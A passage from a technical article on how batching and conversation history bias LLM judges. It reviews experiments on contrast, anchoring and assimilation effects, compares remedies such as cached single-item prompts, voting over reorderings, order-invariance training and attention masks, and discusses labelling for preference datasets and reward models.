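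For a search query about the length of a flea's life cycle, GPT-4o gave the final four passages an average score of 0.88 when they followed four highly relevant passages and 1.74 when they followed four irrelevant ones. The table shows the final passages' average scores over all ten queries, with 20 random pairs of batches for each.

| Model | 4 + 4 passages, relevant first | 4 + 4, irrelevant first | 8 + 8, relevant first | 8 + 8, irrelevant first |
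|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In all but one of these comparisons, relevant passages lowered the scores of the passages that followed, a contrast effect that range-frequency theory would predict in people. Contrast didn't always make the scores less accurate, since GPT-4o's averages were closer to the human score of 2 after irrelevant passages.

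Llama 2 70B showed contrast in the short batches but a slight reversal in the long ones. The overall reversal was only 0.05 points and barely significant, although scores were clearly higher in the relevant context on five queries and in the irrelevant context on two. Chen and colleagues suggest anchoring might explain the reversal, since people sometimes rate a second document higher when the first is highly relevant, but they didn't test this.

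A judge had both read and scored the earlier passages before it reached the final ones, presumably giving many high scores in one batch and many low scores in the other. Any assimilation towards those scores would have reduced the contrast. The experiment therefore measures the net effect of the earlier passages and their scores.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used 49 queries, GPT-3.5 and two somewhat newer models, Llama 3 8B and 70B. It reports only the absolute difference between the two contexts, so we can't tell whether the newer models also contrast. It mainly tested whether instructions to adopt a personality reduce the difference. Low neuroticism reduced it in six of eight set-ups for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5.

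These results are weak evidence for using personality prompts. An instruction with no effect would beat the default in about half the set-ups by chance. The study also didn't measure accuracy, and a prompt that made the judge give every passage a 1 would eliminate the difference.

### Conversations full of yes or no

Temkit tested whether a run of similar verdicts in a conversation affects the next one. In about 84,000 calls, twelve models judged 63 test items, deciding whether code was ready for production, forum comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. Each model judged each item in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

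In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the judge's most common answer differed from its answer in a fresh conversation. Temkit also reports an average shift of about 5 percentage points towards the prevailing verdict, but this direction conflicts with the study's own formula:

bias score = share of prevailing answers after the history − share of the same answers in a fresh conversation.

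Balanced histories have no prevailing answer, so the formula treats "no" as the prevailing one. Under this formula, a positive score should mean that the judge moved towards the prevailing verdict. The average score was −0.052, yet Temkit interprets the negative sign as conformity. The table shows what each interpretation implies, using the results for the first 11 models.

| History | Bias score | According to the formula | According to Temkit's interpretation |
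|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.107 | 10.7 points more "yes" | 10.7 points more "no" |
| Balanced | −0.097 | 9.7 points more "yes" | 9.7 points more "no" |
| Mostly yes | +0.049 | 4.9 points more "yes" | 4.9 points more "yes" |

If the formula is right, every kind of history made the judges more lenient, and histories of rejections made them the most lenient, which would be contrast on top of a general shift. If Temkit's interpretation is right, judges followed the prevailing verdict, but balanced histories made them almost as strict as histories of rejections did. Either way, −0.052 is an average of three different effects, so it doesn't measure conformity.

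Other results in the study support the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 when it judged code in a fresh conversation, and that average rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. Temkit also lists the five borderline comments whose verdicts changed most after mostly-no histories. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each one all ten times in fresh conversations and approved each one all ten times after those histories.

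Much of the shift, whatever its direction, seems to come from simply having judged other items. Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, before having two small models judge code. The bias score went from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The average shift was no larger after 50 turns than after 5. Temkit concludes that a few one-sided verdicts are enough to cause the shift, and supports this with a test in which the same two models saw five mostly-no turns among 45 balanced ones. The bias score was between −0.36 and −0.39 whether the five turns came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. But these models also averaged about −0.38 on the same items after 50 balanced turns, so the five mostly-no turns may have added nothing.

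The shift was larger when the judge was uncertain. The average bias score was −0.127 for items on which a judge's answers varied most between fresh conversations, and −0.041 for items that got the same answer every time. Xie and Alanwar also found more flips among items a judge had labelled with low confidence.

Replies with no clear yes or no make the size of the effect less certain. About 7% of replies were like this, often because the reply from Qwen3 30B or Claude Opus 4.6 was that it depends. They occurred in 9.7% of fresh conversations and 6.3% of those with a mostly-no history. Excluding these replies, the average shift was 0.17 standard deviations. It would be 0.025, or almost no effect, if they had all gone against the effect and 0.32 if they had all gone with it, though both extremes are unlikely.

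In these conversations, Temkit supplied the earlier verdicts. In a smaller test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, so the earlier verdicts were their own. When the items went from clearly good to clearly bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. The worsening items could explain this rise without any pull from earlier rejections, and the average shift compared with fresh conversations was only 0.015. The average shift was larger, at 0.116, when good and bad items were interleaved, but it didn't grow as the conversation went on.

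### A low score for an earlier attempt

A judge may also see the score that an earlier version of the same item received. Suppose a chatbot revises its advice about the jumper until a judge gives it at least a 4 out of 5. If the system keeps a record of each attempt, the judge can see the last version's score of 2.5 before reading the new one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with 20 texts, including summaries, stories and code reviews, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5 in three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave no history. In the second, it described the text as a revision, and in the third, it also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always below the pass mark of 4 and was unrelated to the text's quality.

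The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the one that gave no history.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

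Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, and the change for Llama 3.1 8B could have been due to chance. The two judges with the largest shifts were leading commercial models of 2025, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily less affected. The average shift was −0.05 for code reviews and about −0.3 for the other kinds of text.

These results look like anchoring, but every prior score was a failing one, so the judges may have been reacting to the earlier failure itself. Anchoring predicts that a prior score of 1 will pull the new score down further than a 3.9 will, whereas a reaction to failure could be the same for both.

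Two follow-up tests with GPT-4.1 suggest different explanations for the effect of a prior score. On one creative writing task, the model gave the text 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 on average when the prompt included a prior score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was reacting to the earlier failure. On a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27, which is consistent with anchoring. A linear fit gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.2 when the prompt gave no history.

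Kapetanovic and colleagues also used the summary to test two changes to the prompt. The prior score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when the judge had to analyse each criterion first, and by 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the overall drop remained. The warning may have stopped the anchoring but not the reaction to a failed attempt. This is a guess from one text, and the experiment can't separate the number's effect from that of the other details in the record. A test with prior scores above 4 would help separate them, since anchoring should then raise the new score.

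A further experiment with company data gives clearer evidence of assimilation. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories of compliance with a company's rules. For 219 messages, the researchers showed it one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it gave that particular wrong label to 18.7% of messages, up from 11.4%, so it moved towards the label it had seen and didn't just become stricter. The warning worked better here. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown.

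Earlier labels also make mistakes harder to correct. On 222 messages that another model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it hadn't seen the wrong label and 11.3% when it had. A second judge that can see the first one's verdict is therefore a poor independent check.

### Separating verdicts from texts

In a normal batch or conversation, good items usually come with good verdicts, so an experimenter can't tell whether the earlier items or their verdicts affected the judge. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to approve or deny 65 requests, such as for refunds or warranty repairs, under written rules. The requests were close calls, which the model had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it judged them on their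 own.

Each prompt also contained three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. For example, one customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the rules guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours. In one set of past cases, customers had played for less than two hours and deserved approval. In another, they had broken some rule. Yao and colleagues marked all three cases as approved or all three as denied, or left out the decisions. The table shows how often the model approved the new request.

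| Decisions shown for the past cases | Facts supported approval | Facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions on earlier cases from "deny" to "approve" raised later approvals by 41.7 points on average, so judgments moved toward the earlier decisions (assimilation). The facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect when the prompt showed no decisions, with approvals 26.2 points lower after cases that deserved approval than after cases that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two effects were +32.7 and −21.0 points.

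The effect of the facts may not be a bias. Seeing three customers who had played for less than two hours makes it easier to notice that the new customer played for three hours, and a judge could reasonably count this against the request. But the facts did more than correct the model's mistakes. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about as large on those they would approve (−24.6 points) as on those they would deny (−23.3). Yao and colleagues can't tell whether the model raised its standards after seeing good cases or paid too much attention to what the new request lacked.

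The pull of past decisions depended heavily on how similar the cases were. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9.0 points, and the true effect might be zero. Changing the facts still lowered approvals by 22.3 points.

### What could explain both directions

These results suggest that earlier texts push a judgment away and earlier verdicts pull it closer, and that verdicts pull much more strongly when they concern something very similar. This is a conjecture, since only Yao and colleagues varied texts and verdicts separately, but it fits the other experiments fairly well.

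A prior score for an earlier version of the same text is an extreme case, because the judge sees a verdict on nearly the same item but no other text to compare it with. We would therefore expect only assimilation. In threshold priming, the other passages concern the same query but say different things, so the contrast between texts should outweigh the pull of their scores. Temkit's histories consist of unrelated items with correct verdicts, so they should also produce contrast. It is unclear whether they do, because the formula for the bias score implies contrast and Temkit's interpretation does not.

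We can also estimate the net effect when all the recorded decisions are correct. With near-copies of the same request, the model approved 44.1% of requests after approvable cases and 28.7% after deniable ones, so assimilation outweighed contrast by about 15 points. With copies of a different request, Yao and colleagues' averages imply that contrast would outweigh assimilation by about 7 points.

A test with the model's own verdicts gave a similar result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after approving the earlier cases than after denying them. The test used only 32 requests, so the difference could have been due to chance.

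The difference between a batch and a conversation might also matter, since a judge in a conversation can't read later items before it answers. Yao and colleagues found no sign that the format alone changes the direction of the effects. On a separate set of requests, they presented the past cases as a user's message, as the model's own message or as the result of a database search. In all three formats, the recorded decisions had an effect of 41 to 46 points and the facts had an effect of −28 to −32 points. None of these formats is quite the same as a batch in which the judge writes all the verdicts itself.

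The task probably also matters. People tended to repeat their previous score when rating translations but to avoid repeating their previous label when judging the order of events. The similarity of the items doesn't obviously explain this difference. Nor does the conjecture explain why Llama 2 70B behaved differently in long batches, or why even a balanced history changed verdicts in Temkit's study.

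If the conjecture is right, the score of one response in a batch affects the score of another more when the two responses have more in common. The short method for cleaning the jumper (A) and the detailed one (B) give the same advice, so a mistaken 3 for A could also lower B's score. A mistaken 9 for the response that recommends bleach (C) should affect B's score less, because B and C have little in common.

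## Ways to reduce the influence of other items

Putting each response in a separate prompt is the surest way to stop one response's score from affecting another's. Developers usually batch items to save money, but some providers now charge so little for repeated instructions that separate prompts can cost about the same. Developers who still batch items can try to average out the influence, train the judge to resist it, or change how the model processes the prompt.

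### Separate prompts with cached instructions

Before a model answers a prompt, it calculates internal values for every token. *Prompt caching* saves these values for the start of the prompt (the prefix), so later prompts with the same prefix can reuse them at a lower price. For an LLM judge, the prefix contains the instructions and rubric, and the item follows.

Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in each item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a share of the normal price. An item alone in an uncached prompt costs S + L. For the other options, Xie and Alanwar give the cost per item, in full-price input tokens, as

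- cS + L for one item with a cached prefix
- S/k + L for a batch without a cache
- cS/k + L for a batch with a cached prefix.

The table shows the cost per item for instructions of 2,000 tokens, items of 200 tokens and batches of 25.

| Prompt | c = 0.1 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, no cache | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| One item, cached prefix | 400 | 300 | 250 |
| 25 items, no cache | 280 | 280 | 280 |
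| 25 items, cached prefix | 208 | 204 | 202 |

At c = 0.1, caching cuts the cost of single-item prompts by 82%, but they still cost 43% more than an uncached batch. They cost less than the batch when c is below 1/k, which is 0.04 here.

For some models, c is already below that level. OpenAI sets c at 0.1 for most models from GPT-5.6 onwards and at 0.05 for four newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1 and a few others, and 0.1 for the rest. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input for 1,000 of these items would cost $22 if they were scored one at a time without a cache, $2.80 in batches without a cache, and $2.50 one at a time with a cache.

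These figures leave out the cost of the output and of saving the prefix. Both companies charge 1.25 times the normal price for a standard cache write, which adds only the price of 2.5 tokens per item if one write serves 1,000 items. A large job may need several writes, because a cached prefix expires after five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI unless another request renews it. OpenAI also stores the prefix on individual machines, so above about 15 requests per minute, some requests may go to a machine that doesn't have it.

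The prefix must also match exactly, so all the shared text has to come before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts end with the request for a verdict, so they would need reordering, and that could change some labels.

Short instructions may not qualify for caching. Xie and Alanwar put the minimum at 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, and OpenAI's is 1,024 for recent models. With 500 tokens of instructions and no cache, an item costs 700 tokens alone and 220 in a batch of 25. Adding worked examples until the prefix reaches 1,024 tokens allows it to be cached, which lowers the cost of a single-item prompt to the equivalent of about 302 full-price tokens. OpenAI recommends checking that the longer prompt still gives stable results.

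Caching avoids reprocessing the instructions, but *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that the model still attends to the whole prefix each time it writes a token. This hardly matters for a judge that writes one digit, but it slows down one that writes long explanations.

Separate prompts remove the influence of the other items completely but keep the weaknesses of single-item scoring, such as bunched scores and frequent ties. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. A fresh conversation needs to drop only the earlier items and verdicts, so it can still reuse the cached instructions, although Temkit says that it means giving up prompt caching.

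As a cheaper compromise, Temkit suggests using separate conversations only for items the judge is uncertain about. This would catch many of the unstable decisions but not all, because some decisions that a judge makes confidently on single items also change from batch to batch.

### Voting over reordered copies of a batch

A pair of responses has only two possible orders, so an experimenter can show both. A batch of 25 items has about 10²⁵ orders, so an experimenter can try only a few. The BatchPrompt method runs the same batch in several random orders and takes each item's majority verdict.

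Reordering a batch never changes its membership. If a batch contains unusually good answers that make the judge stricter, every copy of it contains those answers. Averaging an item's scores over m orders leaves a variance of

V + R/m,

where V is the variance due to membership and R is the rest of the variance due to the batch. More orders shrink only the second term.

Suppose the batch contributes 10% of the variance in scores, with 1.7 points coming from which items are in the batch and 8.3 from everything else. This is close to the average split in Xie and Alanwar's voting experiment. Averaging scores over nine orders reduces the batch's contribution to 1.7 + 8.3/9, or about 2.6 points. If half the items get a yes, their threshold model predicts that the flip rate will fall from 14.4% to 7.6%. With unlimited orders, it would still be about 6.1%.

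To measure the effect of voting, Xie and Alanwar ran two random sets of batches in nine orders each, using the five small models on harm and grading. They then compared the majority verdicts between the two sets:

| Orders in each vote | Share of flips that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

For Qwen3-8B's harm ratings, for example, taking a majority vote over nine orders of the batch reduced the flip rate from 14.1% to 7.6%. Batch membership explains only some of the remaining flips. According to the threshold model, 42–45% of flips would remain even if membership had no effect, because nine votes don't cancel all the variation from order and a majority vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting votes helped only slightly, leaving 49–60% of flips.

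Scoring a batch in nine orders also costs more than the single-item prompts the batch was meant to replace. In the earlier example, the nine orders cost 1,872 tokens per item with a cached prefix and 2,520 without one, compared with 400 for a single-item prompt with a cached prefix.

### Voting over different batches

If the experimenter also changes the neighbours each time, the effect of batch membership (which items are judged together) averages out too. Xie and Alanwar compared two majority verdicts, each taken over three batches, and found that they differed on 7.6–13.7% of harm and grading decisions. Verdicts from two single batches differed on 11–22%. Using more batches would reduce the disagreement further, and batch membership would not set a lower limit on it.

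However, the majority does not necessarily converge on the single-item verdict. Suppose an answer passes when the judge grades it alone but passes in only 30% of random batches. One batch will disagree with the single-item verdict 70% of the time, while the majority of many batches will disagree nearly every time. Voting removes random variation around the usual batched verdict, so if that verdict differs from the single-item one, more votes make the disagreement more consistent.

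Xie and Alanwar graded every item in fifteen random batches and compared the results with the decision made when the item was graded alone. The decision from one batch differed from the single-item decision on 10.9–19.8% of items, depending on the model and task, and the majority decision across all fifteen differed on 8.4–17.8%. On average, using fifteen batches removed only about a fifth of the disagreement, and going from nine to fifteen changed the disagreement rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

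Adjusting the threshold to correct for a judge's general strictness in batches removes part of the remaining disagreement. For Gemma-4-E4B on harm, it reduced the disagreement from 17.8% to 8.9%. On average across all the models and tasks, though, 82% of the disagreement remained, so most of it was specific to individual items.

The disagreement is a problem for a dataset that combines batched and single-item verdicts, such as Koralewski and colleagues' advertisements, even if the batched verdicts are no worse. The items retried one at a time may be judged by a different standard from the rest. Averaging over varied batches can still improve a ranking, but fifteen batches make little sense as a way to imitate single-item grading. In the example, they would use 3,120 tokens per item even with a cached prefix.

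### Training the judge to ignore order

Unlike voting, which must be repeated for every new item, training is done only once. Frohmann and colleagues trained judges to give each item a similar score when the order of the items changes. In their main task, the judge grades 20 passages per prompt for relevance to a search query, from 0 to 3. A program adds a line with a placeholder grade for each passage, reads the model's probabilities at that point and calculates the expected score. Because the judge doesn't write the grades itself, its earlier verdicts can't affect later ones, but the other passages still can.

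During training, the model scores each set of passages in two random orders. For each passage, the quantity that training tries to minimise (the loss) is

(score in the first order − target)² + λ × variance of the scores across orders.

The first term keeps the scores tied to relevance. The targets come from the same model before training, so the method needs no human labels. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises disagreement between the two orders.

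Suppose a passage has a target of 2, its scores in the two orders are 2.2 and 1.6, and λ is 5, the value chosen for this task. The first term is 0.04. Each score is 0.3 from their average, so the variance is 0.09 and the total loss is 0.04 + 5 × 0.09 = 0.49. If the passage had scored 2.2 both times, the loss would be 0.04. Without the first term, the model could reach a loss of zero by giving every passage the same score.

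Frohmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in five ways, including this one, and tested the resulting models on 18 collections of passages. The five models were almost equally good at ranking, but reordering the passages changed which ones they scored above a threshold and retained. The overlap between the passages retained before and after reordering ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, measured as the number retained both times divided by the number retained at least once.

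The table shows the untrained model and three of the trained versions. It also includes two other tasks. In one, a second model answers questions using the five highest-scoring passages. In the other, the judge's scores determine which response in a preference pair is labelled chosen and which rejected.

| Judge | NDCG@10 | Overlap of retained passages | Answers that change | Preference pairs that change |
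|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.370 | 0.44 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.71 | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained on scores from one order | 0.449 | 0.66 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Trained on scores averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.74 | 14.9% | 72.4% |
| Trained with the order penalty | 0.459 | 0.84 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

The order penalty produced the most stable trained judge on all three tasks. On passages and answers, this judge was more stable with a single order than the untrained model was when averaged over ten orders, and it used a tenth of the inference compute. On preference pairs, the averaged untrained model was slightly more stable.

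Two-thirds of the preference pairs still changed after training. This figure overstates the problem, because the judge was choosing from four to eight responses, many of which may have been close in quality. On the four test sets with clearly right and wrong choices, the share of prompts where the judge's top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others fell from 65% to 45%. Accuracy with a single order rose from 68.0% to 71.9%, while the untrained model averaged over ten orders reached 73.7%.

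The training also reduced the effect of which other passages were in the set, although the loss never compared sets with different passages. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced one of the 100 candidate passages, the top ten among the other 99 changed for 75% of queries with the untrained model, 65% after training on one order and 36% after training with the penalty. The training did not reduce the effect of renaming the passages' labels.

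Using two orders roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, and training the main model took about 90 GPU-hours. The method is therefore practical only for people who can train their own judge. The experiments included only judges that score immediately, so the method hasn't been shown to work for judges that reason before scoring.

### Preventing items from attending to one another

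A developer who controls the software that runs the model can prevent the model from drawing on one item in a batch while it processes another. When a language model processes a token, *attention* gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much the model draws on it. An *attention mask* sets some of these weights to zero. In a batch of ten responses, a suitable mask lets the model draw on the shared instructions and the earlier part of the tenth response when it processes a token in that response, but not on the other nine.

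The mask alone doesn't make a verdict independent of the item's slot. Three other things need attention:

- *Position numbers.* A model numbers the tokens in a prompt. After 2,000 tokens of instructions, the first 200-token item would normally start at position 2,000 and the second at 2,200. Each item has to start at 2,000, as it would in its own prompt.
- *Keys.* If the items have keys such as c0 and c13, the key can affect the verdict. It has to be the same for every item or independent of the slot.
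- *Verdicts.* If the model writes all its verdicts after the last item, it can draw on every item again. Each verdict has to depend only on the instructions and its own item. In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026), the mask also covers the tokens that the model writes, which makes longer answers possible.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses a mask and shared position numbers for the options in a multiple-choice question, so the model processes each option as if it were the only one.

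LinkedIn uses the same approach to decide which qualifications a member's profile supports. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) compares it with the company's earlier system, which put 20 qualifications in a prompt and wrote a list of yes-or-no answers. Reordering and regrouping the qualifications changed 0.86–24.8% of the old system's labels, depending on how much training data it had. With the mask, at most 0.01% changed, probably because of rounding differences.

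The new system also used fewer input tokens per label. It needed 32 with 200 masked qualifications, compared with 63 for the old batches of 20 and about 770 for one qualification per prompt with no cache. On profile updates, it produced 1.9 times as many labels per second as the old system, although LinkedIn also changed the software and retrained the model. With the largest training set that has results for both, the two systems agreed with the reference labels almost equally often (88.0% and 87.8%).

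A full mask in effect scores each item on its own, with the compute of a batch. It also prevents the judge from usefully comparing items. In the search about sea otters and kelp forests, for example, a masked judge couldn't use one passage to see why another is relevant. *From Generation to Scoring* rules out the method for listwise ranking and for finding duplicates, because both depend on comparing items.

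Frohmann and colleagues' results suggest how much a judge can lose without comparison. They gave their trained judge the same items together and one at a time:

| Task | One at a time | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best maths answer | 0.711 | 0.807 |
| Choosing the best response in RM-Bench | 0.755 | 0.715 |
| Finding passages that answer a question | 0.918 | 0.961 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 0.459 | 0.459 |

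The scores are NDCG@1 for the first two tasks and NDCG@10 for the others. Showing the model the items together raised its scores on maths answers but lowered them on RM-Bench, which contains responses designed to mislead a judge. The model was trained on groups of items, so these figures may exaggerate the advantage of showing items together.

Some of the comparison can take place during training instead. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes a recommendation model in which a mask keeps the candidates separate, but the training loss compares their scores. Its rankings stayed stable when the candidates were reordered, and their quality remained competitive.

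Changing the attention scheme of an existing model can make its rankings worse. Frohmann and colleagues applied a scheme called PINE to Qwen3-4B without retraining the model. On one collection, NDCG@10 fell by 0.122 and the rankings became less stable. PINE doesn't isolate the items completely, so this result isn't evidence against a full mask, which gives the model the same context as an ordinary single-item prompt.

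### Mixing good and bad items

The cheapest remedy is to mix items likely to get a yes with items likely to get a no. Temkit recommends this when separate conversations are too expensive, because the share of "no" answers rose steadily in conversations that went from good items to bad ones, but not in conversations that alternated between them.

This is weak evidence that mixing reduces the influence of earlier verdicts, because alternating the items also removes the decline in their quality. A general shift remained in the mixed conversations.

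Frohmann and colleagues ran a better test. A search engine had ranked 100 passages, and the judge scored them in five prompts of 20. At first, each prompt contained passages with neighbouring ranks, so the top candidates were together. Assigning the passages to the prompts in turn, so that each prompt had a mixture of ranks, raised the untrained judge's NDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.422, probably because scores from different prompts became easier to compare. But the overlap between the passages retained under different orders rose only from 0.439 to 0.443, which could be due to chance.

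Mixing items therefore seems to help make batches comparable, but not to keep individual decisions stable. Xie and Alanwar's random batches contained a mixture of items, yet many decisions still changed from one batch to another.

A developer also has to guess which items are good before the judge scores them. Scores from an earlier round can help, as in BatchEval, but they require another call. A batch is hard to balance when one verdict is rare. If only 3% of studies belong in a review, a batch with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant studies needs extra relevant ones from elsewhere. The extra studies could also distort the verdicts. Hida and colleagues tested only one review where about half the studies belonged, and in that review batching made Llama 3.3 70B reject many more of them.

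## Labels for preference datasets and reward models

Scores that shift from one batch to another can still be good training data, depending on whether the training compares scores only within a prompt or also across prompts.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

The usual reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a number, r. Developers train it on pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, adjusting it to reduce

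loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))).

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, whether the scores are 8 and 7 or 4 and 3. Both responses answer the same prompt, so this loss never compares scores from different prompts.

A *regression* reward model learns to predict each response's score, usually by minimizing the squared error. The scores must mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, as they must when a developer keeps every response above a threshold as an example for further training.

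Suppose two judges score two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Response | Deserved score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee on a wool jumper | Short method (A) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | Detailed method (B) | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Limescale in a kettle | Vague advice (E) | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| | Vague advice with one useful tip (F) | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Judge 1 sees both responses to a prompt together and always gives the better one an 8 and the other a 7. Its scores are ideal for training on pairs, because they put B above A and F above E with the right gaps. But a filter with a threshold of 6 would keep all four responses, and a regression model would learn to give poor kettle advice high scores.

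Judge 2 scores each response alone on a coarse scale. The filter correctly keeps only A and B when it uses these scores, but the responses within each pair get equal scores, so neither pair provides a preference label.

A strict or lenient batch matters more when a program compares scores from different batches than when it compares scores from the same one. If A and B share a batch, a shift that affects both equally cancels out when the program subtracts one score from the other. But suppose A should get a 7 and B an 8. If A is in a batch that raises scores by a point and B is in one that lowers them by a point, A gets an 8 and B a 7, and the preference label is wrong.

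The scores of a reward model trained on pairs have the same limitation. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one whose scores on a benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. They warn that such a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, the range of its training labels, so they recommend regression models for filtering with a fixed threshold.

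Reinforcement learning often doesn't need a common scale. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a chatbot with their reward model, they had it write four responses to each prompt and compared each response's reward with the average of the other three. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not have changed these comparisons.

Rewards based on rankings discard absolute quality altogether. *Voting with the Graph* describes a formula that turns a ranking of G responses into rewards:

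reward = 1 − 2 × position / (G − 1),

where the best response has position 0. The four jumper responses would get 1 for B, 0.33 for A, −0.33 for the question about the jumper's colour (D) and −1 for the advice to use bleach (C). Four excellent responses would get the same rewards, as would four terrible ones.

Comparing responses to different prompts is one way to connect the scales. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports experiments in which these comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, and helped most when responses to the same prompt were too similar. But the experiments used an existing reward model as the standard of quality, so they don't show whether people or LLM judges can make such comparisons reliably.

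### How graders labelled four datasets

For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that this made collecting comparisons faster, since a ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking can't form a cycle, but they aren't independent, because one misplaced response can make several of them wrong. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they trained it on all the pairs from each prompt together.

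A year later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4 in *UltraFeedback*. For each of about 64,000 instructions, they put four responses in one prompt and had GPT-4 score all four from 1 to 5. It did this separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They chose joint scoring to make the scores less random.

GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score in a separate call. A reward model trained with these single-item scores was 62.0% accurate on WebGPT, a set of human preferences, compared with 65.2% for one trained with the joint scores. On three other sets, the difference was at most 1 percentage point. These results are weak evidence for Cui and colleagues' recommendation to score several responses together. The joint scores also covered four separate qualities, which could explain the improvement on WebGPT.

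HelpSteer2 combines scores with comparisons. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and first rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. Because annotators could see both responses while rating each one, the ratings aren't strictly single-item scores.

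*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same comparison scale for a much larger dataset of 40,476 pairs. The dataset covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people contributed labels, with three to five judging each pair.

Annotators in different parts of the project used the scale differently. Those who judged general questions, science and code came from one company and mostly rated one response clearly better. The multilingual annotators came from another company, and their combined ratings were most often close to a tie. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the responses.

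Both HelpSteer teams removed many uncertain labels. The HelpSteer2 team kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely, and left out another 22% whose average rounded to a tie. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The higher figure covers only the labels the team kept, so it doesn't mean that people usually agree this well when they compare two responses.

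### When ratings and comparisons disagree

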